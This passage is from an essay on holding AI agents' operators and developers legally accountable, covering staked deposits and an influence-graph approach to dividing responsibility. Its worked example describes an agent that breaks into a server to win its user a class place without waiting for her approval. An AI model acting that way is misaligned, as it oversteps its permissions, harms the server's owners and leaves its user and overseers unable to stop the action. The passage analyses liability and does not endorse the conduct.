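A staked deposit gives a victim money to collect without making the agent a legal person. The operator locks up money before the agent starts and loses some or all of it if the agent breaks agreed rules. The money remains available even if the operator stops responding. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes digital credentials tied to individual agents, with staked collateral that the agents would lose for misconduct. A platform could run a simpler version with an ordinary payment account.

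A deposit would suit the small, frequent harms that nobody takes to court. If an anonymous operator had to leave $500 with a site before running an agent there, the site could spend the money on cleaning up after the agent. The operator could keep a pseudonym but would still risk losing the deposit.

Large deposits are expensive for people whose agents perform few tasks. Locking up $50,000 costs $2,500 a year if the money could otherwise earn 5%. This adds 25 cents to each task for a company whose agent performs 10,000 a year, but $50 for someone whose agent performs 50. A deposit big enough to cover serious harm would therefore exclude most hobbyists, and insurance would probably be cheaper for everyone else. One deposit also must not secure a hundred agents, or the first accident will leave nothing for later victims.

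Someone has to decide when the operator forfeits the deposit. Software can check whether an agent exceeded twenty edits a minute, so an automatic penalty is reasonable for breaking that limit. Deciding whether a blog post is defamatory requires human judgment and a right of appeal, particularly since a rival might provoke or impersonate an agent to make its operator lose the deposit. The deposit should also count towards the damages without capping them. If an operator could settle any claim by forfeiting $500, victims could be left without full compensation, as they could be if the agent were an underfunded legal person.

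### Tracing an agent's conduct back to people

If the law doesn't treat an agent as a person, courts still need a way to describe what it did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose one in *Operational Agency*. A court would use the agent's observable features as evidence about the humans behind it, without giving the agent rights or duties. The agent's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. The court would then graph how developers, businesses, users and software had influenced one another, and use the graph to divide responsibility.

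Alice chose the goal, a place in a class, but the willingness to break into a server to get it came from the model or the product. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it recognised the break-in as sensitive, but nothing in the software made it wait for her answer. Responsibility therefore falls mainly on the developer and the company that supplied the assistant. If Alice had written "get me in, whatever it takes", the graph would show her as much more responsible.

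Mapping the influences on an agent in a graph is more useful than asking whether the agent intended anything. It also makes it harder for a company to use a complicated supply chain to avoid responsibility, because every influence must be traced to a person or organisation. But the graph doesn't show each party's share of the liability, and two experts could draw the same accident differently. Permissions, test results and records of who changed what should also count for more than the agent's written reasoning.

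Using an agent's goal-seeking as a substitute for human intent also risks unfairly imprisoning a person for an intention that only the software appeared to have. It may still be fair to infer from an agent's design that its developer should have expected a break-in, and to order the developer to pay.
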